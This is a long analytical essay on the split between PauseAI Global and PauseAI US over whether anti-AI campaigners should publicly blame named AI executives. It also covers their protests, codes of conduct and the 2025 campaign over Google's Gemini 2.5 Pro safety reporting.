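# PauseAI's protests and the dispute over naming and blaming the heads of AI companies

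## PauseAI, its rules of conduct and its protests at AI companies

PauseAI is a protest movement that campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, until developers can do it safely and under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. Two separate organisations now use the name. PauseAI Global is the international body that grew out of Meindertsma's group, and PauseAI US is the organisation that Holly Elmore founded and directs. Both want an international treaty, but they disagree over whether campaigners should publicly blame the individuals who run AI companies, and their alliance ended over this in 2026.

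Protesters can name a chief executive in three different ways. Addressing a leader means asking that person to do something. For example, marchers in London on 28 February 2026 wanted Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, to say that he would support a pause. Citing a leader means quoting the leader's own warnings as evidence that the danger is real. PauseAI Global's 2026 statement *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* quotes Altman's remark that a mistake with AI could mean "lights out for all of us". Blaming a leader means saying that a named person is morally at fault for what they or their company do. According to AI Productivity's report *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest*, a placard at the same London march read "Demis the Menace", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. That is a mild example, and Elmore's are much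 harsher. The dispute is about blaming leaders, since PauseAI Global routinely addresses and cites them.

### One name, two organisations

Meindertsma put his job on hold to start the group, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page. The name came from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute is now PauseAI Global's largest single funder.

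Meindertsma no longer runs PauseAI. Its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who joined in November 2023 and led the French chapter before taking over. Fournes is responsible for strategy, budget and outside relationships. PauseAI describes itself as a federation of local chapters, which PauseAI Global coordinates. Meindertsma's present role is unclear. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, lists him as chair of the board, but PauseAI's official page does not include him in its leadership team.

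Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to research wild animal welfare at a think tank. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she writes that after the 2023 letter she saw an approach nobody was trying. Her organisation wants a treaty to pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and further development is safe. It also campaigns for federal and state safeguards, according to *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, a 2026 recruitment notice. PauseAI Global calls for much the same thing, a worldwide halt "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control".

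Outsiders could easily miss the distinction between PauseAI Global and PauseAI US. PauseAI Global listed Elmore next to the heads of its Spanish, German and French chapters, and described PauseAI US as one of several national organisations that run their own campaigns under global coordination. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), da Rui and Fournes already called PauseAI US a distinct entity with its own leaders and approach.

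By 4 September 2026, Fournes had gone further, telling supporters in an email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". He objected to attacks on people's character, which he called "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence", and invited supporters in the United States to keep working with PauseAI Global. The word "current" leaves room for a reconciliation under new leadership. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued over the email in the thread *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. One commenter welcomed the distinction, having hesitated to join PauseAI UK after taking Elmore's manner for the policy of the whole movement.

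### Protests at company offices, 2023 to 2025

PauseAI describes a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, on 23 May 2023, as its first public action. But PauseAI's early list of protests includes two that began a few days earlier, at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), for *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that when he turned up to the first protest at DeepMind, the only other person there was its organiser, Alistair Stewart.

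At DeepMind that May, protesters demanded a summit to pause AI. One PauseAI notice from the following month, for a protest at a convention centre in Melbourne, names Altman because he was giving a talk there. The list consists of dates and places. It doesn't record the turnout in Brussels or whether anyone there carried a sign naming a person.

On 12 February 2024, protesters gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco, an event that PauseAI also counts as its own. Holly Elmore organised it around what she called a "small ask", that the company stay out of military work. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she called herself a "one woman show" on media communications and regretted a factual error in the protest's description.

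Over the following year PauseAI directed its biggest efforts at governments, with protests in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and a larger round for the French summit in February 2025. It protested at a company again on 30 June 2025, outside Google DeepMind in London, over safety commitments that it accused Google of breaking. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated the crowd at a few dozen people. PauseAI's message to the company, on its event page, was "Stick to your commitments".

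PauseAI's list of protests up to February 2024 and its milestones up to June 2025 include no protest at Anthropic, although Elmore now criticises Anthropic's leaders more than anyone else.

On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after he had a fainting episode and two doctors told him to end the fast. All three acted as individuals and not for PauseAI. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that Reichstadter left a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking for a meeting, and demanded that Amodei explain why he believes he has the right to risk human lives. That demand both addresses Amodei and blames him, so the two categories can overlap.

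### The London march and what followed in 2026

PauseAI UK put chief executives at the centre of its demand at the march of 28 February 2026. Its main partner was Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns against harms from existing AI products and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. The marchers set off from OpenAI's London office and walked through the streets around King's Cross, where Google and Meta also have premises. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300, which is consistent with Transformer's estimate of 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including a discussion assembly after the march.

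The organisers asked for a conditional pause, a commitment to stop frontier development if every other major developer credibly does the same. PauseAI called it a pause "in principle" on the event page and added that independent auditors would have to monitor each company and country. Hassabis had already told the reporter Emily Chang that he would support one. The organisers wrote, "So one down, two to go!", meaning that Altman and Amodei were left.

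The press release therefore presented Hassabis as an example for the others to follow. PauseAI also cited all three men in it because each had signed a statement warning of the risk from AI. The speeches and chants that Transformer describes targeted companies and the industry as a whole. Outside Meta, the crowd shouted "no" when asked whether it trusted the tech giants with people's jobs, data and children. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, warned about autonomous weapons. The "Demis the Menace" placard fit poorly with the organisers' message because it mocked the only one of the three chief executives who had given them what they asked for. One placard in one report is weak evidence about the crowd, but it does suggest that organisers have little control over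 what protesters write on their signs.

Two San Francisco marches made a similar demand under another name, Stop the AI Race. Trazzi, the former hunger striker, helped organise the one in March 2026. Nearly 200 people called on Amodei outside Anthropic to commit publicly to pausing, then took similar demands to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism reported that PauseAI members took part.

The second march, on 11 July, went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Robin Sloan, who took part, put the crowd "in the low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). The marchers wanted every major lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly did so too, a demand Sloan liked because a company could meet it. He also quoted a recent post in which the Anthropic Institute said it expected the company would slow down or temporarily pause if others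 at the frontier verifiably did so. That is close to what the marchers wanted, but weaker than a commitment.

According to Yildirim (2026), in *Politicians to Humanity*, Amodei suggested in an essay published on 12 September that the industry slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and both Altman and Musk backed him. Slowing down falls short of stopping, but the chief executives were by then publicly supporting much of what protesters had been asking of them. This matters for any argument about whether leaders respond to polite requests, to pressure or to neither.

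PauseAI UK aimed its protests that autumn at the government. In mid-September campaigners stood outside Downing Street, on Wednesday the 16th according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) but on the Tuesday according to Foot. Days earlier Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and tens of thousands of people had just signed up to the campaign. On 21 November PauseAI held what it described as its largest rally yet, with around 1,000 people calling for a moratorium on advanced AI, according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language report by the news agency Anadolu, describes only "hundreds" marching in London that weekend, so the larger number may be too high.

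Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds more marched to Downing Street behind giant satirical heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The environmental group Extinction Rebellion organised the march with Pull the Plug, PauseAI UK's partner in February. Pull the Plug seems more willing than PauseAI UK to use ridicule.

### What the codes of conduct cover

PauseAI Global has two codes of conduct. Anyone who takes part in its protests is supposed to follow the protesters' code, eight pledges that PauseAI publishes on its website. Participants promise not to engage in "any form of physical or verbal aggression" or provoke it in others. They also promise to treat everyone with respect, avoid offensive language and derogatory remarks, obey the law, and report anyone who breaks the code.

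Whether this protects the head of an AI company depends on how the code is read. The code singles out fellow protesters, police and bystanders for respect. But the pledge extends to "all individuals", which includes executives, so a crowd chanting insults at Altman would be in breach. A speaker who called one of his decisions reckless probably would not be, and "Demis the Menace" is somewhere in between.

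The community code applies to all PauseAI spaces, including events, online platforms and forums. Its line "Critique ideas, not people" seems to refer to fellow members, though read alone it would rule out blaming anyone. The line appears in a list of encouraged behaviours, beside advice to be patient with newcomers and assume good faith, and most of the document deals with harassment, safeguarding and drugs. The code also lists conduct that can bring sanctions, from an informal reminder to a permanent ban, and this includes name-calling and "singling out individuals for ridicule". PauseAI did not restrict that wording to members, so a moderator could apply it to a joke about Amodei on the group's chat server.

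Neither code clearly covers what a campaigner posts on a personal account. This is a large gap, because Elmore publishes many of her call-outs (her word for public criticism of a named person's choices or motives) on X. PauseAI Global had to go beyond its codes to object to them. It did so first in its statement on respectful dialogue, which calls personal attacks unethical, and then in Fournes's email, which treated character attacks as a matter of nonviolence. Elmore's defenders could cite the honesty entry in PauseAI's own list of values, "We do not sugarcoat our message to make it more palatable", though a few lines later PauseAI also tells members to be extra careful not to look crazy.

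The evidence on PauseAI US's rules comes mainly from what Elmore told Goldman. She said the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views, and that it explicitly prohibits violence. None of the rules she described to Goldman limits what members may say about an executive.

### Lawbreaking, and the turn to Congress

Both organisations oppose illegal action, and Elmore has enforced this herself. Reichstadter was once a volunteer team lead at PauseAI, and Sam Kirchner had also been involved in the movement. Both men wanted civil disobedience that broke the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which protested at OpenAI's offices.

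Campaigners take the rule seriously because of what later happened with Stop AI's founders, Reichstadter and Kirchner. In early December 2025 Reichstadter went to jail in San Francisco for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises. Kirchner disappeared after an alleged assault on another Stop AI leader, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI's current leaders say that the group removed both founders in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. The person whom PauseAI Global now faults for breaching its commitment to nonviolence is the same person who expelled members for proposing to break the law, and the two sides are using "nonviolence" in different senses.

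Elmore's own protests have moved away from company offices. In February 2024 she was organising outside OpenAI. When someone attacked Altman's home in April 2026, she was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She described the Washington work to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means".

*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an attendee's account of that year's gathering of pause campaigners. Participants made signs, trained in lobbying, held meetings and protested, and local organisers described going back to their representatives repeatedly. The attendee found the event more reasonable than expected and left more supportive. PauseAI US has since set out to recruit volunteers who know AI governance to run local groups for five to ten hours a week. It wants these groups to put grassroots pressure on lawmakers.

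## The case for criticising companies without attacking individuals

In its statement on respectful dialogue, published after the April 2026 attacks on Altman's home, PauseAI Global wrote that it avoids personal attacks "because we believe this approach to be unethical", and expressly denied that its reason was tactical. If it means this literally, evidence that personal attacks work shouldn't change its position.

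Most of the statement, though, is about what respect will achieve. PauseAI predicts that respectful dialogue "will lay the foundations for a pause", and the argument behind that prediction has roughly four steps:

- Many people in the AI industry believe they are stuck in a race they can't stop.
- A pause needs their cooperation.
- They will only cooperate if there is trust between them, their rivals and the people asking them to stop.
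- Personal hostility destroys that trust.

PauseAI leaves the last step implicit, but it needs something like it to get from good manners to a treaty.

All four steps are claims about how people think and behave. PauseAI also makes a separate moral claim, that attacking people personally is wrong whatever the consequences. It doesn't argue for this claim or define a personal attack. Abuse clearly counts, and few people would disagree with PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), which condemned "intimidation and harassment" along with violence after the first attack on Altman's home. But accurately saying that a powerful person made a reckless decision is much less obviously unethical.

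The first step of the argument has the best support. PauseAI points to whistleblowers and to its own staff, many of whom left the industry. But people who quit may not think like those who stayed to run the companies. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports a similar view from Hassabis, who does run one. He argued in February 2025 that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race. He also doubted that countries would agree on rules, and gave climate change as a discouraging precedent.

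The second step is weaker, partly because executives' goodwill would help PauseAI's plan but isn't essential to it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call for a treaty that binds everyone, including companies that would never choose to stop. That requires governments to act, which they think will happen when enough voters care. PauseAI also offers no evidence that harsh criticism makes executives less willing to pause.

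Da Rui and Fournes give tactical reasons for restraint. They want PauseAI's protests to look mainstream, and they worry that violent factions could join the movement and destroy its legitimacy. They also draw on the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought movements need "rebels" as well as patient organisers, and place PauseAI among the organisers. But this is only an argument for PauseAI's own restraint. If Moyer is right, the wider movement has some use for people who are ruder than PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes still refuse to ally with anyone whose tactics they expect to foster violence or undermine their aims.

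Da Rui and Fournes say Meindertsma now sits on PauseAI Global's board, but he doesn't appear to have directly addressed whether campaigners should blame companies or the individuals who run them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any of these arguments as his personal position.

### What it means to be stuck in a race

Da Rui and Fournes describe the race as a coordination problem for most of those in it. A chief executive who would most like every company to pause, but would rather keep racing than stop alone, will continue until rivals credibly agree to stop. An agreement that binds those rivals changes the executive's calculation in a way that condemning the executive doesn't.

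This is why the London marchers asked for a conditional pause. A leader with these preferences gives up very little by promising to stop if everyone else does, and a leader who refuses may simply want to win. The demand is therefore a rough test of which leaders really have these preferences. It can mislead, since a leader might also refuse because they doubt that anyone could verify the agreement, and a cynical leader could promise to stop because they believe the condition will never be met.

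Da Rui and Fournes concede that a company pausing on its own is "no long-term answer", so PauseAI Global doesn't treat running a frontier AI company as proof of bad faith.

### Chief executives as witnesses

PauseAI relies heavily on the people it is trying to stop to support its claim that AI is dangerous. Its statement on respectful dialogue quotes Altman and counts Amodei and Musk as allies who share its concern. Da Rui and Fournes even argue that AI research would end tomorrow if everyone believed what the leaders of frontier companies believe.

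In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His proposal is particularly useful to campaigners who want governments to take a slowdown seriously, because he heads a leading AI company.

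Critics of harsher rhetoric argue that campaigners underrate how much Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have helped them by acknowledging the risk of extinction. If the heads of the leading developers dismissed that risk as science fiction, journalists and politicians would find it much easier to ignore a few dozen people with placards. On this view, the three men have made a pause more likely, even if they oppose one now.

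I think this is partly right, but there are two good replies. First, scientists might have raised the alarm anyway once the models became impressive enough, and PauseAI's statement also cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Second, campaigners are usually comparing the present with a world in which the same leaders draw the obvious conclusion from their own warnings and ask governments to stop them, not with one in which these companies don't exist.

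Quoting someone as a witness to the danger is also in tension with declining to blame them. Every quotation that PauseAI uses to show that the danger is real also helps to show that the speaker knew about it, and a chief executive who believes that AI could kill everyone but builds it anyway seems more culpable than one who has never thought about it.

### The 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind

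PauseAI's campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model Google released in March 2025, is the best example of its approach in practice. It concerned the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary pledges that Google and other companies had agreed to. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* focuses on two of them. In commitment I, companies pledged to assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In commitment VIII, they pledged to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing the risks.

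Google released the model to the public for free on 25 March without publishing a safety report. Its head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that this was because the release was "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on the missing document six days later, and Google did not answer questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had been involved. Google published a short model card, its usual document for reporting safety tests, on 16 April. A longer version on 28 April mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

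PauseAI worded its accusation fairly carefully, saying that Google had violated the spirit of commitment I and had explicitly violated only commitment VIII. Google had some room to argue, because "as appropriate" is a loose phrase and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the pledge of public transparency had an exception for sensitive commercial information. But companies were still supposed to share more detail with governments in such cases, and it is hard to see what commercial secret Google would have revealed by saying whether a government institute had tested the model.

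Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reports that campaigners staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices at the protest on 30 June. A mock trial is confrontational, but in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI accused the company of having "broken their promises". PauseAI wanted Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state which governments and outside groups tested each model and when.

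The same demands appeared two months later in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The published list has 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties (the first news reports gave 60). The signatories accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

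A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute. But the company told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. This was worse than what the parliamentarians had alleged, which was only that Google refused to say whether the institute was involved. Google also named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

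Google was not obviously the worst offender. Musk's xAI had released Grok 4 in July without any safety report, and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that his group chose Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. It is sensible for a British group to choose a target by location, but that would be a poor reason to single out Hassabis as unusually blameworthy.

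### Whether the letter blamed Hassabis

The letter was addressed to Hassabis and cited his statement that artificial general intelligence might arrive within five years. It is less clear whether the letter blamed him. The closest it comes is the phrase "when you released Gemini 2.5 Pro", where "you" could mean either Hassabis or his company. Its other accusations are against Google or Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK published comments from six of the signatories alongside the letter, and none of the comments mentions Hassabis.

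PauseAI UK's letter to Hassabis complained about what his company had promised and done, and the complaint did not depend on his motives or character. If he had resigned the day before it was sent, PauseAI UK could have sent his successor nearly the same letter, changing the name and removing the line about his forecast. I would therefore say that the letter blamed the company, even though it was addressed to Hassabis.

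Still, it is hard to separate criticism of a company from criticism of the people who run it. Breaking a promise is a moral failing, and readers will wonder who decided to break it. Nolan's article carried a photograph of Hassabis, captioned with the accusation against the company he leads. PauseAI can't prevent people from associating a company's misconduct with its best-known figure, however it words its criticism.

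The restraint probably made it easier for politicians from across the spectrum to sign. They could complain about a missing safety report without having to agree on whether Hassabis is a bad person. I doubt a letter attacking his character would have attracted so many of them.

### What changed afterwards

Google behaved differently when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Pichai introduced the launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, in which Hassabis and a colleague wrote that Google had given "early access" to bodies like the UK institute. They named the same three outside testers as in August. Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month, although the model was officially still a preview.

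Google met some of the campaign's demands. It published the safety report much sooner and named several testers without being pressed, although it didn't give the dates of their tests. The launch announcement contained no timeline for reports on future models.

It is much harder to show that the campaign caused the change. Da Rui and Fournes point out that the early access came a couple of months after the letter, but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection. Journalists had been criticising Google since April, before the protest. Google DeepMind had also worked with the institute since November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), so its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse from its normal practice. Isaac and Larter announced a wider research partnership with the institute in December 2025 and didn't mention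 the campaign.

PauseAI's letter would look less important if OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute early access to their models without a public campaign against them. This was the subject of a parliamentary question in January 2026, but Narayan (2026), in the government's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute had tested. My guess is that the letter helped somewhat, mainly because it led to Google's embarrassing admission to TIME, but I wouldn't put much weight on that.

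### The objection that "the race" excuses everyone

The main objection to PauseAI Global's position is that a company's decisions are made by people, who choose when to release a model, what to tell journalists and how much to spend on safety. If each of them can say that a competitor would otherwise have got there first, nobody is responsible for a race that all of them are running. Some of them also founded the companies that sped up the race, so it is odd to describe them simply as trapped.

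For example, competition might explain why Google released Gemini before the institute had tested it, but it doesn't explain why the company wouldn't tell a reporter whether the institute was involved. Someone made that choice without being forced to by a rival's progress.

PauseAI Global's best reply is that it doesn't excuse every leader. Da Rui and Fournes distinguish leaders who are stuck in the race from those who are "just reckless" and prepared to gamble with everyone's lives. They don't expect to persuade the reckless ones, but a properly enforced treaty would stop both kinds, so campaigners don't need to work out which leaders are sincere before asking for one. Shaming one chief executive into resigning would also do little if the successor faced the same investors and rivals.

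I find this persuasive as an account of what should end the race, but it doesn't show that naming people is wrong. "Reckless" is already a severe moral judgement. Da Rui and Fournes say that some leaders deserve it, but they don't say which.

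## Holly Elmore's case for naming individuals, and her criticism of Anthropic's leaders

Elmore has criticised Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, by name, and has also criticised people with much less power. She thinks anyone who helps to build AI despite believing it might kill everybody is responsible for that choice, and that others should tell them so in public.

### From the EA Forum to the call-outs

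Elmore used to belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the early researchers and funders in AI safety came from it. In June 2025, she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2022), her running thread on the EA Forum, that the movement had a "serious courage problem". She thought many members cared more about belonging to a tech elite than about what happened to the world.

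Her farewell post on the same forum was angrier, though it included some self-criticism. She wrote that she had been telling people they couldn't change AI companies from within while she tried to change effective altruism from within, and that she would now stop trying. She wouldn't be friends with anyone who worked at an AI lab, but she offered to help them leave. One reader replied that they had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and that writing off people like them was a mistake.

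In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic. Elmore responded on X with "Sellout" and called his long explanation "grade A cope", as she recalls in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, she said that this began her "call-out phase" and that she hadn't expected it to upset people so much. The podcast's host, Liron Shapira, is a member of PauseAI US.

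By February 2026 Elmore was defending call-outs as a campaign. In the journalist Robert Wright's *Is Anthropic Misanthropic?* (2026), she and Wright discussed the strategic risks of naming and shaming, and whether Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on the character of its AI model Claude, is a bad person. In late June Elmore published two essays, "On callouts" and "On callouts pt 2". She introduced the first by writing that hesitating to correct the builders of dangerous AI would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". In the second she wrote that everyone she had called out had already made "a conscious deal with the devil".

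### Why she names people

Elmore bases her argument on what people at AI companies say they believe. She puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60%, but her argument doesn't depend on that number. She thinks anyone who sees even a 10% chance that their work will help to kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on.

People usually justify Anthropic's work on AI by saying that someone worse would build it otherwise. Elmore calls this "the Anthropic defense" and objects that those who use it can imagine whatever alternative suits them. She has a point, since nobody can check what the world would look like without Anthropic. But she also has to guess at the alternative, at least when she suggests that people could reduce the danger by leaving.

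She then argues that friendship and prestige protect the people responsible. Many campaigners and Anthropic employees come from the same circles, and Anthropic can offer its friends jobs and status. Elmore told Shapira that the industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt. She calls this habit "toxic charity", because it stops people from discussing someone's motive unless that person admits to it. She made a similar complaint about Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and puts the risk of catastrophe at about 70%. She compared him to a bank regulator whose office is in the bank and whose friends all work there.

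Elmore wants public disapproval to counteract this by making it less comfortable to stay. She thinks Anthropic employees answer polite questions with a rehearsed explanation of why Anthropic has to build AI, but that an insult might make them look inward. She also believes that Anthropic relies on its staff feeling righteous, and that hiring someone as well liked as Carlsmith made his new colleagues feel better about working there. She called him a sellout to try to take away some of that reassurance.

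Call-outs can also affect onlookers. Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed Elmore for Foom magazine, had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith until her post made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. He found her view clarifying even for people who disagree with it. His is only one onlooker's reaction, however, and it doesn't show that call-outs lead employees to resign.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes the general case for this approach in *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry*. He argues that warning about abstract risks isn't enough, because people direct their moral judgements at other people. He adds that campaigners look like hypocrites if they say a technology could end humanity but won't condemn anyone for building it. He would also stigmatise the industry's funders and lobbyists, and even people who defend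 it on social media.

Miller's point about hypocrisy is stronger than his psychological one. The psychological point may explain why blame gets attention, but people also morally judge scapegoats, so it doesn't show that they will blame the right person. His list is also too broad. Someone who argues for Anthropic online has almost no control over what Anthropic does, and campaigners who treat that person like Dario Amodei lose the link between blame and responsibility that makes Elmore's argument plausible.

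### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Elmore took much of the material for her criticism from *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). In it, Carlsmith estimated a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He thought that Anthropic itself might play an important part in this, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought that no developer had an adequate plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) acceptably safe.

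Elmore told Shapira that Carlsmith had listed every reason not to go and then gone anyway. This leaves out a large part of what he wrote. His new job was to help design Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and he gave several reasons for thinking this mattered:

- A model could do catastrophic harm while obeying badly chosen instructions.
- The rules might affect other dangers, such as powerful people misusing AI.
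- He thought he was unusually well suited to the work.

Carlsmith also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He agreed that restraining AI development was extremely important, but argued that people inside a company could help too, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

Money played some part in Carlsmith's decision, so "sellout" has some basis. On LessWrong, where *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* also appeared, a reader asked why he would accept shares in a company whose models he might have to judge unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to take the shares for now, partly to donate more and partly for his own security and his family, and to keep reconsidering. But Elmore told Shapira that the decision came mainly from excitement, and guessed that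 Carlsmith had seen how much attention Askell was getting. Carlsmith did write that he wanted closer contact with frontier AI development, but Elmore offered no evidence for her guess about Askell.

Another of Elmore's readers was bothered that Carlsmith hadn't explained why he didn't sign the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it is safe. He did explain on LessWrong, saying that he was unsure what kind of public support such a ban should require and that he might still sign.

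Shapira suggested that new employees should insist on the right to say publicly that somebody ought to stop Anthropic. Carlsmith had already secured something similar. He needs Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as freely as he wanted. Elmore would reply that he is still helping to build AI. They agree on more than her one-word post suggests, since Carlsmith himself worried that his joining would lead people to trust Anthropic too much. He thought he could limit this by writing candidly about the danger, but Elmore thinks his candour makes the decision worse because it shows that he knew about the danger when he joined.

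### What she says about the Amodeis and Askell

One way to tell criticism of conduct from criticism of character is to ask, as with PauseAI UK's letter to Hassabis, whether the complaint would still make sense if someone else held the job. Several of Elmore's complaints about Dario Amodei would. She argues that Anthropic shouldn't release its models if they are as dangerous as it says. Shapira disagreed with her about Fable, a recent Claude model that he thought was a net benefit, but he shared her worry about the race to superintelligence.

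She also blames Amodei for being eager to work with the US military, and Anthropic for wanting to keep control over how the military uses Claude. Her view that elected governments, not private companies, should be in charge of powerful AI could explain both complaints, which otherwise sound inconsistent.

Elmore also says that Amodei puts on a "concerned nerd act". After a memo leaked in which he accused OpenAI of saying whatever would impress its employees, she concluded that he was really describing his own behaviour. Nobody outside Anthropic is well placed to judge either claim.

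Elmore had a different complaint about Daniela Amodei, whom she called a "kayfabe-er", after the wrestling term for pretending that staged fights are real. After watching her in a documentary about AI, Elmore compared her to a tobacco executive because she talked about Anthropic as a business. Elmore thus criticises Daniela for not seeming worried enough, even though she also criticises Daniela's brother, Dario, for seeming worried. It is hard to imagine a manner that she would accept from either of them, which suggests that she really objects to what they are building. Her more serious charge, that Daniela is as culpable as Dario, rests on Daniela's position as a co-founder and president of the company.

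Elmore's criticism of Askell most closely mixes objections to the work with judgments of character. She thinks it is wrong for one company to write the values of a system that may become enormously powerful. When Shapira pointed out that Askell leads a team and considers other people's views, Elmore answered that even twenty people would be far too few. This is a reasonable objection to Anthropic's whole approach, and it would apply to anyone in Askell's job. But Elmore also called Askell one of the most "egocentric" and "hubristic" people ever, and said she was a bad person because she seemed to enjoy being seen as Claude's mother. Even if Askell does enjoy it, that is very little evidence that her work is wrong.

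Neither Askell nor the Amodeis seem to have replied to Elmore directly. The closest thing to an answer is Dario Amodei's changing position on a pause. In December 2026, three months after he called for the industry to slow down, he said he would support a pause in frontier development if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He still opposed a delay by the United States alone.

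This is close to the conditional pause that the London marchers asked Amodei for in February. It also weakens one of Elmore's complaints from July, that Anthropic uses China as an excuse and never says "let's pause". She could fairly answer that the condition lets him keep building as long as nobody meets it. A good test would be how hard Anthropic works for such an agreement.

### Which of her factual claims hold up

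Elmore's most important factual claim is about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards that its models need as their abilities grow. She says that Anthropic replaced its commitments twice when they became inconvenient, and largely gave up on the approach in the third version. Carlsmith also listed revisions of the RSP among the controversies over Anthropic within the AI safety community.

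But Elmore also says that Anthropic violated its commitments. To support that, she would need to show that it did something its policy prohibited at the time, not just that it rewrote the policy. Her better point is that outsiders have little reason to trust a company's promises if it can change them whenever they would force it to stop. She is especially critical of Evan Hubinger, who helped write the first version of the policy and once argued to her that conditional commitments were a better route than a pause. His public estimate of the risk of extinction drew much attention in September 2026, so at least one of the people she faults for staying has been useful to campaigners from the inside.

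Elmore also claims that Anthropic makes people sign non-disparagement agreements, or promises not to criticise the company, like those that caused an outcry at OpenAI. Carlsmith also mentions criticism of "secret non-disparagement agreements". It is less clear whether Anthropic still uses them, and for whom. Carlsmith was free to publish a very critical assessment of the company just before he started work there, but that doesn't show what employees have to sign when they leave.

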